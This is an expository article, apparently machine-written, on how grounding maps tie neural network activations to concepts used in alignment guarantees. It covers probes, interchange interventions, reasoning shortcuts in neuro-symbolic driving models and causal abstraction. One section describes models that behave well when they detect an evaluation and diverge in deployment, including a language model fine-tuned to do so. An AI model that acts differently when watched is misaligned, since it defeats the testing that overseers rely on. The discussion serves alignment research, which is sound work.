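# Choosing the map from a neural network's internal states to the human concepts named in alignment guarantees

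## What a grounding map is and why alignment guarantees depend on one

A neural network is a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of numbers, called weights, that training adjusts. Given an input, such as a sentence or a camera image, the network computes intermediate numbers, called activations, layer by layer before producing its output. A layer of a large language model produces thousands of activations for each piece of text, and we can treat them as one vector, h, in a space with one dimension per activation. Researchers call such a vector a representation when they take it to carry information about something, such as the position of a car or the truth of a statement.

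A network's activations are not labeled with human concepts such as "belief", "harm" and "deception". A grounding map is a function g that takes an internal state h and returns a concept, or a value of a concept, from a list that people have drawn up. For example, g(h) might be "the model takes this statement to be true". An alignment guarantee is a claim, proved or supported by evidence, that a system has or lacks some property stated in human concepts. The guarantee needs a grounding map whenever the property concerns what goes on inside the system. "This model never asserts what it believes to be false", for instance, is neither true nor false of a given network until someone has settled which of its states count as believing.

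Researchers use two basic tools, probes and interventions, to find and test such maps. A probe is a small model, often a weighted sum with a threshold, trained to read a concept off the activations. Researchers might feed the network a thousand statements already labeled true or false, record the activations h for each, and train the probe to predict the labels. If the probe then classifies new statements correctly, the activations carry information that correlates with truth. The network may not use that information, so researchers test whether it does with an intervention. They overwrite part of h mid-computation, keep the input the same, and observe the output. If the model switches from asserting a statement to denying it, that part of h contributes to the answer.

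### One network under two maps

Let h(x) be the internal state on input x and y(x) the output. The honesty guarantee is then that, for every input x in some range, y(x) never asserts a statement while g(h(x)) is "believed false". This condition depends on the internal state only through g.

A hypothetical network that judges statements has just two activations, h = (u, v). It asserts a statement when u is positive and denies it otherwise. Its states fall into four clusters. One candidate map, g₁, identifies belief with the sign of u, and a rival, g₂, identifies it with the sign of v.

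| Cluster | (u, v) | Output | Under g₁ | Under g₂ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: everyday truths | (1, 1) | asserts | believed true | believed true |
| B: everyday falsehoods | (−1, −1) | denies | believed false | believed false |
| C: technical truths | (3, 1) | asserts | believed true | believed true |
| D: popular misconceptions | (1, −1) | asserts | believed true | believed false |

Suppose the tests covered clusters A, B and C. Both maps agree with every label, and the network passes under both. The maps disagree on the fourth cluster, even though the network's weights, activations and outputs are the same in both cases. Under g₁, the network believes the popular misconceptions, so it is honestly mistaken and the guarantee holds. Under g₂, it asserts things it believes to be false, so the guarantee fails.

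More data from the tested clusters would not help. Data from D would help if anyone could label it. Everyone knows the misconception is false, but the labels would have to record whether the model believes it. Intervening shows that u drives what the network asserts, because changing u flips the output and changing v does not. But concluding that u is the belief requires assuming that the network asserts what it believes, which is what the guarantee was supposed to establish. Evidence that v steers some other behaviour, such as which sources the system consults before it acts, would instead favour v as the belief.

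### Why look inside at all

A developer can avoid these questions with a guarantee about outputs alone. *Internalizing Safety Understanding in Large Reasoning Models via Verification* (2026) defines compliance by a function that takes a set of safety specifications, a prompt and a final answer, and returns 1 for safe and 0 for unsafe. The function does not take the model's activations or the reasoning it writes before its answer. Somebody still has to decide what "safe" means, but they apply the word to text that people can read.

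This approach is weak because nobody can examine every output. *On the Limits of Behavioral Alignment* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) treats this as a problem of identifiability, which asks whether the evidence rules out all hypotheses but one. Here, a hypothesis about alignment specifies how the system behaves in every possible interaction. A test covers only a finite set of interactions, and the system may detect cues that correlate with being tested. The main theorem assumes that the evaluator sees behaviour only in that finite set, that under some candidate hypotheses the system's behaviour depends on such cues, and that two different hypotheses agree on everything in the test but differ elsewhere. Both hypotheses then produce the same distribution of test data, so no procedure that uses only those data can distinguish them.

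The proof is short because the conclusion follows mostly from the last assumption. Santos-Grueiro presents the theorem as conditional and acknowledges that it would not hold if constraints fixed behaviour outside the tests. Its relevance therefore depends on whether the assumptions fit real systems. In one illustration, an agent crosses a grid containing lava. Blue guardrails flank the bridge in all 1,000 test layouts but appear only half the time after deployment. An agent that takes the safe path when guardrails are dense and a shortcut through the lava when they are not will behave the same in testing as an agent that always avoids lava. Santos-Grueiro also fine-tuned Llama-3.2-3B, a small language model, to comply perfectly when the prompt openly signalled an evaluation and to diverge when the context signalled one implicitly.

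The total variation distance between behaviour in testing and behaviour in deployment is at most √(2I), where I is the information in the context about whether a test is under way. If I is 0.005 bits, the probability of any action can differ by at most 0.1 between the two. However, few evaluators can measure I, and a limit on the difference does not show which hypothesis is correct.

Two systems with the same test record may compute their answers differently, so internal evidence could help distinguish them. Santos-Grueiro mentions this possibility, but adds that showing that particular internal features correspond to robust alignment and not to superficial heuristics remains an open problem. Showing this requires justifying a grounding map. Internal evidence therefore gives researchers more information, but it also raises a second identifiability question, this time about the map.

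### The permutation argument

There are n! one-to-one maps from n distinct internal states to n concepts (n factorial, the product of the whole numbers from 1 to n). Four states allow 24 maps and ten allow 3,628,800. Structure might narrow these down. If the states are related to each other in the same pattern as the concepts, the right map would presumably be the one that preserves those relations.

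The mathematician M. H. A. Newman attacked a philosophical version of this hope in *Mr. Russell's "Causal Theory of Perception"* (1928). Bertrand Russell had held that people know only the structure of the external world. Two systems have the same structure if one can pair off their members so that related members of one always correspond to related members of the other. Newman pointed out that any collection with the right number of things can take on any structure, because any list of pairs can count as a relation. Learning that some relation or other gives the world a certain structure therefore tells us little beyond how many things the world contains.

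In one of Newman's examples, a society has four people: A knows B, B knows C, C knows D, D knows A, and there are no other acquaintances. Suppose four clusters of activations form a ring like this, and so do four concepts. If an analyst may pick any relation on the clusters, all 24 ways of matching clusters to concepts preserve the ring. If the only relation allowed is nearness in activation space, 8 of them preserve it, because the ring can be rotated to any of four positions and also flipped. The two counts correspond to two readings of Newman's objection that Lutz (2017) distinguishes in *Newman's Objection is Dead; Long Live Newman's Objection!* On the first, structural knowledge is only knowledge of how many objects there are. On the second, it is far from trivial, since it covers how the objects are related and lacks only which object is which.

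If a pattern of activations had no symmetries, only one assignment of concepts to activations would fit it. Even then, someone has decided that activations close to each other must correspond to concepts with similar meanings, and the structure doesn't justify that decision.

The philosopher Hilary Putnam applied a similar argument to language as a whole. In *Realism and Reason*, Putnam (1977) imagines a consistent theory that is ideal by every standard people could apply. By a theorem of logic, the theory has a model, a set of objects of which it is true, with as many members as the world has pieces. Pairing each member with a piece of the world and carrying the relations across gives a correspondence between words and things under which the theory is true of the world. In *Models and Reality*, Putnam (1980) holds the observational words fixed for everything humans can observe, and many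 correspondences still remain. A tester who has labels for clusters A to C is in a similar position. Putnam also considers the idea that the brain, like a computer, computes in an inner language. He asks how the symbols of that language come to apply to anything outside the machine if the program for using it refers only to what is inside.

The usual reply is that causes and history connect words to things. "Cat" refers to cats because cats, not cherries, began the causal chains that lead to people's use of the word. Putnam expected this reply and answered that the word "causes" needs a referent too. *Putnam's Paradox* (Lewis, 1984), which credits Newman with having anticipated Putnam's original argument, argues that this answer confuses two demands. A causal constraint requires an interpretation to conform to the actual causes, whatever anybody says about them, which is different from requiring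 it to make some theory about causes come out true. Lewis favoured another constraint, that words refer by preference to classes with natural boundaries rather than gerrymandered ones. He accepted causal connections as part of the descriptions that speakers attach to their terms.

Neural networks are an easier case than the one Putnam had in mind. Lewis distinguishes adding a few new terms to a language that already works from fixing the reference of an entire language at once, and only the second leads to the paradox. A researcher studying a network is in the first situation. The words "car" and "true" already have their meanings, and the researcher can observe which inputs produce which states and which states change which outputs. Such facts rule out the great majority of the n! assignments, including any that map "car" to a state that only pictures of dogs produce.

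The maps that remain, such as g₁ and g₂, each have a reasonable causal record, and philosophers' theories of content differ on which causal or historical facts should decide between them. Arguing that a successful network must represent something doesn't help much with this choice. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) borrows the "no miracles" argument from the philosophy of science, which holds that a network that predicts new cases well would be a miracle if its representations did not at least approximately correspond to things in the world. If it is right, this argument gives us reason to expect that both u and v track something real, but no reason to call one of them belief.

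This kind of ambiguity also affects working systems. *GRAIL* (2026) describes agents that learn spatial concepts such as "left" while learning a task by reward. It warns that learning alone does not guarantee that a concept carries its intended meaning, and that an agent may systematically confuse "left" with "right", which is a permutation of two labels. The intended meaning had to come from outside the task, so *GRAIL* adds a training signal from generic versions of the concepts, written by a large language model.

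### The symbol grounding problem and a framework for audits

*GRAIL* describes its difficulty as a case of the symbol grounding problem, the question of how a token such as "cat" can be about cats. The best-known illustration is John Searle's Chinese Room, in which a person who follows rules for manipulating Chinese characters as shapes may produce good answers without understanding any of them. Stevan Harnad argued that if only other symbols explain a symbol, the explanation never ends, so he proposed connecting symbols to representations that are not symbolic.

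Quigley and Maynard (2026), in *A Framework for Auditing Grounding Claims*, leave aside how meaning arises and ask how an auditor should check a claim that it has arisen. Their formalism has three spaces: surface forms such as words, internal representations, and meanings. An encoder Φ takes each word to an internal state, and a readout A takes the state to a meaning. Applying one after the other gives the realized interpretation, A∘Φ. The auditor separately supplies an intended interpretation I, which lists what each word ought to mean, along with a measure of distance between meanings. Accuracy on a word is then the distance between its realized and its intended meaning. (Quigley and Maynard use the letter g for the composite A∘Φ. A grounding map from states to concepts corresponds to their readout, A.)

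The encoder stays the same, but the readout and the space of meanings depend on the context and the type of meaning. For the words "red mug", the auditor may want to know which object they refer to, what follows from calling something a mug, or what a speaker commits to by asking for it. A system may pass tests of reference to objects and fail tests of inference or social use. Quigley and Maynard find measurement less settled for social and normative meaning. This is a problem for alignment guarantees because harm and honesty are at least partly social and normative concepts.

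Quigley and Maynard try the audit on a small agent that moves about a ten-by-ten plane in response to two-word commands. Colours name landmarks, directions name unit steps, and the meaning of a command is the sum of the two. The agent succeeds if it ends within 0.5 of the target. Its interpretations of the six single words are nearly perfect, with a largest error of 0.098, and it carries out all six commands from its training. Of the two withheld commands, it carries out BLUE EAST but fails RED WEST, ending 0.580 from the target. It would have ended within 0.5 if it had added its own interpretations of "red" and "west". As part of the audit, Quigley and Maynard also disable the agent's processing of the second word. The agent then fails all seven commands it had carried out, so the mechanism contributes to its present performance. This intervention doesn't show whether the mechanism was retained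 during training because of that contribution.

Quigley and Maynard's treatment of probes matters most for alignment guarantees. If the readout belongs to the system, the audit is about the system, but if the auditor supplies it, as with a probe trained after the fact, it counts as part of the measuring instrument and every result holds only under the interpretation the auditor stipulated. They also concede that agreement with I may show no more than conformity to an analyst's assignment, and that whether the assignment captures the agent's own content is a further question. Writing the assignment down does not answer that objection, but it lets other people inspect the choice and compare alternatives.

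The term "grounding map" has no settled use. Researchers who match networks to algorithms call it an alignment map, and those who train a second model to report what a first one knows call it a reporter. A probe is also a grounding map when someone takes its output at face value. In *Time, Identity and Consciousness in Language Model Agents*, Perrier and Bennett (2026) define a "grounding operation" that runs in the opposite direction, from a statement about an agent, such as that its name is Alice, to a condition on the implementation, such as that the token "Alice" appears in the instructions at the start of its context. In *Concept Alignment*, Rane, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2024) use the title phrase for a broader aim, which is for people and AI systems to understand the world through the same concepts, and argue that this must come before any attempt to align values.

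### Four decisions

Choosing a grounding map involves four decisions: which concepts to translate into, which functions to consider, what counts as a good fit, and which inputs the map must hold for.

The list of concepts is called the concept vocabulary. Sometimes it is written out. In *The Anatomy of Alignment* (2025), a prompt includes instructions for a language model to sort descriptions of a network's features by whether they relate to alignment. Honesty, deception, flattery, power-seeking and shutdown avoidance count as related, while cooking and sports normally do not. Complex planning counts as related even when it is harmless, though another team could reasonably have drawn the line elsewhere. A vocabulary may also fail to fit the system. Rane and colleagues note that young children think a tall, thin glass holds more than a short, wide one containing the same amount of liquid,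 because they lack the adult concept of volume. They also cite an image classifier that labelled images "wolf" because of snow in the background. An observer who translated the child's judgements into claims about volume would misunderstand the child, even though the translation would always produce an answer.

The map family is the set of functions the map may be chosen from. In the four-cluster example, the family of single thresholds on single coordinates contains both g₁ and g₂. If the family is restricted to thresholds on u, g₁ is chosen over g₂, even though we have learned nothing about belief. With arbitrary functions allowed, cluster D can receive any label. According to a recent proof, such functions can match any algorithm to any network under mild assumptions.

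An auditor may judge a map's fit by its agreement with labels, by whether interventions have the right effects, or by evidence of why training retained a mechanism. The verdict also depends on how the auditor aggregates the results. In Quigley and Maynard's plane, a shift of 0.5 in the agent's hidden state moves the meaning by 0.095 on average over 256 sampled directions, so an auditor who averages would call the meaning stable. An auditor who looks for the worst case would not, because the same shift in the worst direction moves the meaning by 0.840, more than the distance that separates success from failure.

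The remaining question is which inputs the guarantee covers. Both maps for the invented network fit everything in A, B and C, the agent on the plane understood every command it had met in training, and the guardrails were there in every test layout. But a guarantee about deployment needs a map that holds on inputs nobody has labeled, and developers can only extrapolate its accuracy there. They can instead narrow the guarantee to the tested clusters. Both maps would then support it, but it would not cover popular misconceptions.

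## A driving model whose concepts can be swapped without changing its answers

Some models are built with named internal states. In a neuro-symbolic predictor, a neural network called the concept extractor takes an image and outputs a value for each concept on a fixed list, such as "pedestrian" or "red light". A logical rule, written in advance, then computes the answer from those values alone. A concept bottleneck model has the same two stages, but it usually learns the second one from data, often as a weighted sum of the concepts. In both designs, an output responds to pedestrians only if training makes it do so, even though naming it "pedestrian" can make the grounding map seem already chosen.

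*Symbol Grounding in Neuro-Symbolic AI* (Marconato, Morettin and colleagues, 2026) surveys how training can fail to give a model's concepts their intended meanings. Its main example is a car that must stop if its camera shows a pedestrian or a red light. The training data are dashcam images, each paired with the correct action. Concept labels are expensive, so developers often leave them out. The part of the model that extracts concepts from the images then gets feedback only on whether the resulting action is correct.

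### Twenty-seven maps that drive equally well

Suppose a scene may or may not contain a pedestrian, and may or may not contain a red light. That gives four kinds of scene, and for each scene the extractor outputs one of four pairs of values. If its output is the same for all scenes of one kind, the extractor defines a deterministic map from true pairs to predicted pairs, and there are 4⁴ = 256 such maps.

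| True scene | Correct action | Predicted pairs that produce it |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | go | neither |
| Pedestrian only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Red light only | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |
| Both | stop | pedestrian only, red light only, both |

So 1 × 3 × 3 × 3 = 27 maps always give the correct action. One is the intended map. The other 26 are reasoning shortcuts, which assign concepts wrongly but still yield every correct answer. One shortcut swaps pedestrians and red lights. Another outputs "red light only" for every scene that calls for a stop, so the model never reports a pedestrian.

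More footage of the same four kinds of scene would not rule out any of the 27 maps, because they all already give the correct action in each scene. Less varied footage would let more maps fit. If the training data contained no scene with both a pedestrian and a red light, a map could assign that scene any of the four pairs, and 36 maps would fit.

The number of maps that give perfect driving grows quickly as concepts are added. When M combinations of concepts lead to the same answer, they multiply the count by M to the power M. If the example also includes green lights, only one of the eight combinations permits the car to go (green light, no red light, no pedestrian). The other seven all mean stop, so 7⁷ = 823,543 maps give perfect driving.

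Marconato and colleagues point out that this doesn't matter to someone who wants only correct actions, until the concepts are put to another use. They imagine installing the extractor in an ambulance, which may pass a red light in an emergency but must still stop for pedestrians. Of the 27 maps, 15 would send the ambulance forward in at least one kind of scene with a pedestrian.

Formal verification has the same problem. An engineer may want to prove that the car always stops for pedestrians, and verification tools define "pedestrian" by the output of a trained extractor, which may come from a third party. The proof is easy with this rule because the car stops whenever the pedestrian output is on. It holds for all 27 maps, including the one under which that output never comes on.

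### When correct answers are enough

In the theory, a function α maps each true combination of concepts, g, to the combination the extractor predicts, and a rule β maps concepts to an answer. The function α is a reasoning shortcut if it differs from the identity, some extractor the network could learn produces it, and β(α(g)) = β(g) for every g in the training data. To reduce shortcuts, a developer can change the rule, the range of training scenes, the training objective or the set of functions the extractor can learn.

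Marconato and colleagues also present a theorem on when the concepts are identifiable. It assumes that each image determines which concepts are present, that the concepts determine the answer, and that the rule built into the model is correct. It also assumes that the model's confidence in its best answer drops if it divides its probability between two combinations of concepts that call for different answers. Under these conditions, if there are no deterministic shortcuts, any model that fits the answers as well as possible has the correct concepts. The theorem assumes unlimited data, so it doesn't establish how close a model trained on a finite set of images will come to the correct concepts.

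For the car the count is 26, so the theorem does not apply until someone adds information or constraints. A concept bottleneck model can go wrong in more ways because its second stage can also vary, so it can learn a wrong rule that compensates for wrong concepts. For example, a model might learn to tell whether the sum of two digits is odd from pairs that are both even, both odd, or odd followed by even. It could reduce each digit to 0 for even and 1 for odd, then subtract the second from the first. This gives the right answer on every training pair, but it gives −1 instead of 1 when an even digit comes before an odd one. Even with concept labels, such a model can learn accurate concepts and still learn the wrong rule.

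### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to label the concepts. If annotators label the scenes that contain only a pedestrian, and the extractor generalises to all scenes of that kind, the number of possible maps falls by a factor of three, to 9. Labelling a second kind of stop scene leaves 3 maps, and labelling all three kinds leaves only the intended one.

*A Neuro-Symbolic Benchmark Suite for Concept Quality and Reasoning Shortcuts* (2024) calls concept labels the only general and certain remedy, but says they are seldom available. In the worst case, annotators must cover every combination of concepts, because a flexible enough network can fit the labelled combinations and get the rest wrong. Twenty-one yes-or-no concepts have about 2.1 million combinations, though many never occur on a road. Large pretrained models can supply labels cheaply, but they sometimes get even basic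 visual concepts wrong.

Training on several tasks at once can rule out maps by using the tasks' answers instead of concept labels. If the developer trains the car on both the ordinary rule and the ambulance rule, with a switch that indicates an emergency, the number of maps falls from 27 to 4. All four are correct about pedestrians. They differ only in whether they indicate a red light when a pedestrian is present, which doesn't affect the answer to either task.

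It can be hard to tell which tasks will rule out swapped concepts. Marconato and colleagues describe a model that learns digits from the sum and product of each of two pairs, 4 with 5 and 3 with 2. They claim that only the correct reading of the digits gives the right answers. This seems to be a mistake, since a model that swaps 4 and 5 still gets 9 and 20. Adding another pair, such as 4 with 3, would rule out that swap.

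A developer can also restrict the architecture. If one part of the network receives only the traffic lights and determines the red-light output, while another receives only the people and determines the pedestrian output, there are 16 possible maps and only the intended one always gives the correct action. But this requires separating the lights from the people in every image. Hand-drawn bounding boxes are rarely available, and automatic segmentation introduces errors. The boxes also provide much of the same information as concept labels. How much this restriction helps depends on the rule. When the task is to decide whether two bits differ, processing each bit separately with the same function still leaves one of the 15 shortcuts, which swaps 0 and 1.

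Other remedies need no labels but rule out fewer maps. Requiring the model to reconstruct the scene from its concepts eliminates any map that gives two different scenes the same description. In the driving example, this would leave 6 of the 27 maps, which are the permutations of the three stop scenes. Reconstructing real street images is also difficult.

If some shortcuts remain, the developer can still make the model less confident about the affected concepts. A method called bears trains several extractors, usually five to ten, and encourages them to learn different shortcuts. Their outputs then match for green lights but differ for pedestrians and red lights, so the averaged output is uncertain where the answers don't determine the concepts. A developer with a limited labelling budget can label those cases.

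### Results on driving data

The car example simplifies BDD-OIA, a dataset of driving scenes annotated with 21 yes-or-no concepts that give reasons for the possible actions. For the choice between moving forward and stopping, *Not All Neuro-Symbolic Concepts Are Created Equal* (2023) counts seven combinations of concepts that lead to moving forward, 280 that lead to stopping, and one that leads to neither. If every combination occurred in training and the network could learn any map, the stopping scenes alone would allow 280²⁸⁰ maps, a number with 686 digits. A real network will not learn all of these maps with equal ease, so the figure measures how little the answers constrain the concepts, not how often training goes wrong.

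Researchers can look for shortcuts before training a model. *Constraint-Based Analysis of Reasoning Shortcuts in Neurosymbolic Learning* (2026) encodes BDD-OIA with all 21 concepts and eight hand-written scenes, which cover the main rules on traffic lights, obstacles and lanes. Eight scenes may miss constraints that arise only from rare combinations in the full dataset, so the analysis may overstate the number of shortcuts.

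The remedies have had limited success on BDD-OIA. Marconato and colleagues compare ten, and none of the four that researchers have tried on this dataset removed every shortcut. Two of those four, concept labels and prototypes (which tie each concept to a few labelled examples), had removed all shortcuts on digit arithmetic and on two benchmarks made of simple shapes. *Right for the Right Reasons* (2025) adds prototypes to three types of neuro-symbolic predictor and reports that they reduce shortcuts on BDD-OIA. Both findings can hold, since a method can remove many shortcuts and leave some. But a proof about pedestrians needs the pedestrian concept to be right, and having fewer shortcuts does not establish that.

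There is little evidence on how common shortcuts are outside benchmarks. The survey finds many cases of standard training producing them, but nearly all come from research datasets, where researchers had concept labels to check against. A developer without such labels would not notice a shortcut from the accuracy of the model's answers.

### Whose concepts the labels record

The theory takes the true concepts as given, but in practice they come from annotators, who have to decide what counts as a pedestrian. One team might label a person wheeling a bicycle as a pedestrian, and another as a cyclist. The car should stop in either case, so the driving record is consistent with both labels. Each team could label every scene, bring the count of shortcuts to zero and obtain a model with "correct" concepts, yet the two models would disagree about the person with the bicycle. Labels remove the ambiguity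 because whoever wrote them has already chosen the map. That choice may be a minor matter of convention for pedestrians, but much more depends on who has the authority to write the labels for a concept such as harm.

*Interpretability is in the Mind of the Beholder* (Marconato, Passerini and Teso, 2023) defines the task as learning representations through which a machine and a specific human can communicate. The same representation can therefore be interpretable to one person and not to another. A doctor may need the concept "intraepithelial" to follow a diagnosis, for example, but it would not help a patient. The paper connects this to a "name transfer game", which tests whether the person's names for their own concepts carry over to the machine's variables. On this account, a grounding map is good if the names transfer under it.

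They relate this to disentanglement, the property that each machine variable carries information about at most one of the factors that generated the input. The test is to hold one factor fixed, force the others to change, and measure the largest resulting change in the machine variable. If the variable never changes, the fixed factor alone determines it. The model that outputs "red light only" for every stop scene fails this test, because adding a pedestrian to a scene with no red light switches its red-light output on.

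Only 2 of the 27 maps pass, the intended one and the one that exchanges pedestrians and red lights. The exchange is the only shortcut that a researcher could repair afterwards by swapping the two names. Renaming cannot separate two concepts that a model has merged into one output.

Marconato, Passerini and Teso show that alignment between the machine's concepts and the person's is strictly stronger than disentanglement. For example, a variable might depend only on the distance to the nearest pedestrian but assign its values in a scrambled order, with 10 metres next to 70 and 20 next to 50. The variable would be disentangled, but a driver who called it "distance" would misread it. Marconato and colleagues also show that concept leakage, in which information about one concept gets into the variable for another, is a failure of disentanglement. Leakage can occur in models trained with concept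 labels, so accuracy on those labels does not guarantee that the human names fit the model's variables.

### Latin and English concepts

*Foundations of Interpretable Models* (Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a more general test. A person can translate the model's inputs into their own terms and work out the answer, or run the model and translate its output. If both routes always give the same result, the model is interpretable to that person under that translation. Interpretability therefore depends on both the user and the translation, and in principle any function is interpretable to someone.

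The driving model shows why agreement between the two routes is not enough. If a translation swaps "pedestrian" and "red light", the person still predicts every action correctly, because the rule treats the two concepts alike. Barbiero and colleagues therefore also require the translation to be sound, meaning that a term and its translation apply to the same objects. Translating the English "red" as the Latin "rubrum" is sound because both words apply to red things, but translating it as "unum" ("one") is not. A feature that picks out the digit one can be called either "one" or "unum" without harm, but confusing "pedestrian" with "red light" can do harm.

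Soundness still depends on which objects people check. One of the paper's examples has five objects, and "zero" and "even" apply to the same two. Checking those five would not show that translating one concept as the other is a mistake, but adding a 2 to the collection would. *Actionable Interpretability Must Be Defined in Terms of Symmetries*, a later paper by Barbiero, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026), keeps the requirement of shared meaning and states directly that being able to predict a model's output is necessary but not sufficient for interpretability.

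### Models that display their examples

If a concept's meaning depends on the objects it applies to, it helps to see which objects a model has tied to each name. *Prototype-Grounded Concept Models for Verifiable Concept Alignment* (Colamonaco, Debot and colleagues, 2026) describes a concept bottleneck model that shows this. The model cuts an image into parts, matches each part to the most similar learned prototype, and gives the part that prototype's concepts. It then computes the answer from the concepts. A table lists every prototype as a picture next to its concepts. If only two prototypes carry "red", then for this model "red" means "looks like the first picture or looks like the second".

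Two features of the training procedure make the pictures more trustworthy. Halfway through training, the procedure replaces each prototype with the closest real image part from the training set, so people see a recognisable picture. The model also recomputes its internal code for each prototype from that picture, which prevents the code from containing information that isn't in the picture. Colamonaco and colleagues report accuracy similar to that of the best concept bottleneck models.

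In the driving case, a prototype that showed a person on a crossing next to the words "red light" would expose the shortcut at once. Someone could then correct the entry, delete the prototype or add a new one. The table is less informative about borderline cases, because a neural network still determines what "looks like" a prototype. Two people could approve the same picture of a pedestrian and expect different results for the person with the bicycle.

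These models also need concept labels for training. Colamonaco and colleagues note that a vision-language model, which is trained on images and text together, can supply the labels instead of human annotators. The first version of the table then follows that model's use of the words until a person checks the entries and changes them.

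## Matching a network to an algorithm by intervention

Unlike concept bottleneck models, most networks do not have outputs labeled with concepts, so a researcher who thinks a language model uses a particular concept has to find it among thousands of activations. One approach is to write down an algorithm the network might be running, with the concept as an intermediate variable, and to claim that certain activations hold that variable. If the claim is right, changing those activations should affect the output in the same way as changing the variable in the algorithm. When this holds for every such intervention, researchers call the algorithm a causal abstraction of the network, since it predicts the interventions' effects while leaving out most of the network's detail.

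The usual test case is a task called hierarchical equality, which psychologists have also used to study reasoning about relations. The input is four objects, w, x, y and z. The answer is True if both pairs match (w = x and y = z) or if neither does. So (A, A, B, B) and (A, B, C, D) are True, and (A, B, C, C) is False. The obvious algorithm has two intermediate variables, L and R. L records whether w = x, and R records whether y = z. The output is True when L and R have the same value.

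### Copying part of one run into another

Suppose a researcher claims that a set of activations P in the network's first layer holds L. To test this with an interchange intervention, the researcher runs the network on a source input, (D, D, E, F), and records P. The researcher then runs it on a base input, (A, B, C, C), overwrites P with the recorded values, and lets the network finish.

| Run | L: first pair equal? | R: second pair equal? | Algorithm's answer |
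|---|---|---|---|
| Base (A, B, C, C) | no | yes | False |
| Source (D, D, E, F) | yes | no | False |
| Base, with L copied from the source | yes | yes | True |

Neither input gives True on its own, so a network that outputs True after the swap has not just copied the source's answer. If the network still outputs False, either P does not hold L or the network is not running this algorithm.

A swap can also distinguish algorithms that give the same answer on every ordinary input. Another algorithm for this task stores the identity of the first object and works out everything else in a single final step. If P held that identity, the swap would replace A with D. The input would in effect become (D, B, C, C), and the answer would stay False. This one swap therefore distinguishes the two algorithms, provided that the researcher has already fixed P.

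Perfect matches are rare, so researchers report a score called interchange intervention accuracy. This is the proportion of pairs of base and source inputs for which the network's answer after the swap matches the algorithm's answer after the corresponding swap. On the hierarchical equality task, guessing would score about 0.5.

### Learning a rotation

Early versions of this test assumed that each variable has its own group of neurons. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (Geiger, Wu and colleagues, 2023) uses a very small network to show why this assumption can fail. The network takes two inputs, each 0 or 1, and should answer True only if both are 1. Its two hidden neurons compute h₁ = 0.94x₁ − 0.34x₂ and h₂ = 0.34x₁ + 0.94x₂, and the network answers True if h₁ + h₂ exceeds 1.8. This gives the right answer for all four input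 combinations.

The network's weights rotate the inputs by 20 degrees, which spreads the first input over both neurons, so swapping h₁ alone does not swap that input. With (0, 1) as the base and (1, 1) as the source, the swap raises h₁ from −0.34 to 0.60 and leaves h₂ at 0.94. The sum is 1.54, so the network answers False where the algorithm predicts True. If the researcher rotates (h₁, h₂) back, the new coordinates are exactly x₁ and x₂, and swapping the first of them gives True.

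Distributed alignment search, introduced by Geiger and colleagues, learns such a rotation. The researcher picks a layer and decides how many coordinates to assign to each variable. The method multiplies the layer's activations by a rotation matrix, replaces the coordinates assigned to L with those from the source run, rotates back, and runs the rest of the network. It then compares the output with the algorithm's answer after the same swap and adjusts the matrix to reduce the error, leaving the network's weights unchanged. The algorithm supplies every target answer, so the search looks for the rotation under which the network best fits a hypothesis the researcher already has.

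On hierarchical equality, Geiger and colleagues report that the search found a perfect match in the first layer for the algorithm with both L and R. Its accuracy was 1.00, compared with 0.60 for the best match from a brute-force search over groups of neurons. In deeper layers the best scores were 0.67 and 0.53. The algorithm that stores the first object's identity scored between 0.49 and 0.55 in every layer. These are the best of three runs, measured on the data used to learn the rotation. The researchers also searched the coordinates assigned to L for a part that held the first object's identity and found none, with accuracy again about 0.5. The network seems to represent the relation between the objects without storing their identities.

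A second experiment shows that a match can score perfectly even when the variable's name is misleading. The researchers trained BERT, a language model, to judge whether one sentence follows from another when the two differ by a single word. Their algorithm had a variable for whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car", and the match in the ninth layer was again 1.00. But when they learned a second rotation within the coordinates for that variable, they could separate them almost perfectly (0.97 to 0.98) into two parts, one for the identity of each word. The model had apparently stored the two words there rather than the result of comparing them. An auditor who stopped at the first score would have reported that BERT represents entailment in those coordinates.

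### With unrestricted maps, every algorithm fits

A rotation is a linear function, but nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires one. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, ask what happens if the researcher may transform each layer with any invertible function φ, however complicated. They prove that every algorithm for a task then matches every network that solves it, given five assumptions:

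- One could list the possible inputs one after another, as with all finite strings of text.
- Different inputs always produce different activations, in every layer.
- In every layer, each possible answer has some setting of the activations that makes the network give it.
- The network has enough layers and neurons to hold the algorithm's variables in the right order, with at least one neuron to spare in each layer.
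- The network solves the task.

The theorem covers interventions that copy values from other runs, the kind researchers normally test. "Every algorithm" means every algorithm that gives the right outputs, since one that gave wrong outputs would fail even without an intervention.

The proof builds φ layer by layer. In the simplest case, the swap takes place in a single layer. Ordinary inputs produce only countably many activations there, while a coordinate can take any real value, so φ can give each activation its own value in every coordinate. Any single coordinate then identifies the whole activation, and therefore the input. The coordinate that the researcher has assigned to L determines whether w = x, but it would determine any other variable equally well.

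Copying that coordinate from the run on (D, D, E, F) into the run on (A, B, C, C) gives a mixture that no ordinary input produces, so we can still choose which activations φ maps it back to. The mixture still identifies both inputs, so it determines the algorithm's answer, True. The proof therefore defines φ to map the mixture back to activations that make the network output True, which exist by the third assumption. Because a network's output changes continuously with its activations, a whole region around these activations gives the same answer, so there are enough unused ones for every mixture that can arise.

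Built this way, φ is in effect a lookup table of the algorithm's answers. The network only has to tell inputs apart and be able to give each answer, because the table specifies which answer goes with which input. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as an extreme form of overfitting.

The assumptions are fairly mild for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer, the architecture behind most of them, satisfies the second assumption with probability 1 when its weights are random. Other networks can violate it by mapping different inputs to the same internal state, and some language models may be unable to produce certain words in their vocabulary, although this seems rare. The proof also treats activations as exact real numbers, which computers only approximate.

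The result means that a perfect score cannot support an alignment guarantee unless the map φ is restricted in some way. Suppose a developer wants to show that a model checks requests for harm before deciding whether to answer. On the requests tested, the model's behaviour fits both an algorithm that first computes whether the request is harmful and one that first computes whether it contains certain phrases. If the assumptions hold and φ is unrestricted, both algorithms match the model perfectly under every swap.

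Limiting φ to linear functions avoids this outcome, but the search may then miss concepts that the network stores non-linearly. Sutter and colleagues call this choice the non-linear representation dilemma.

### Matching networks that cannot do the task

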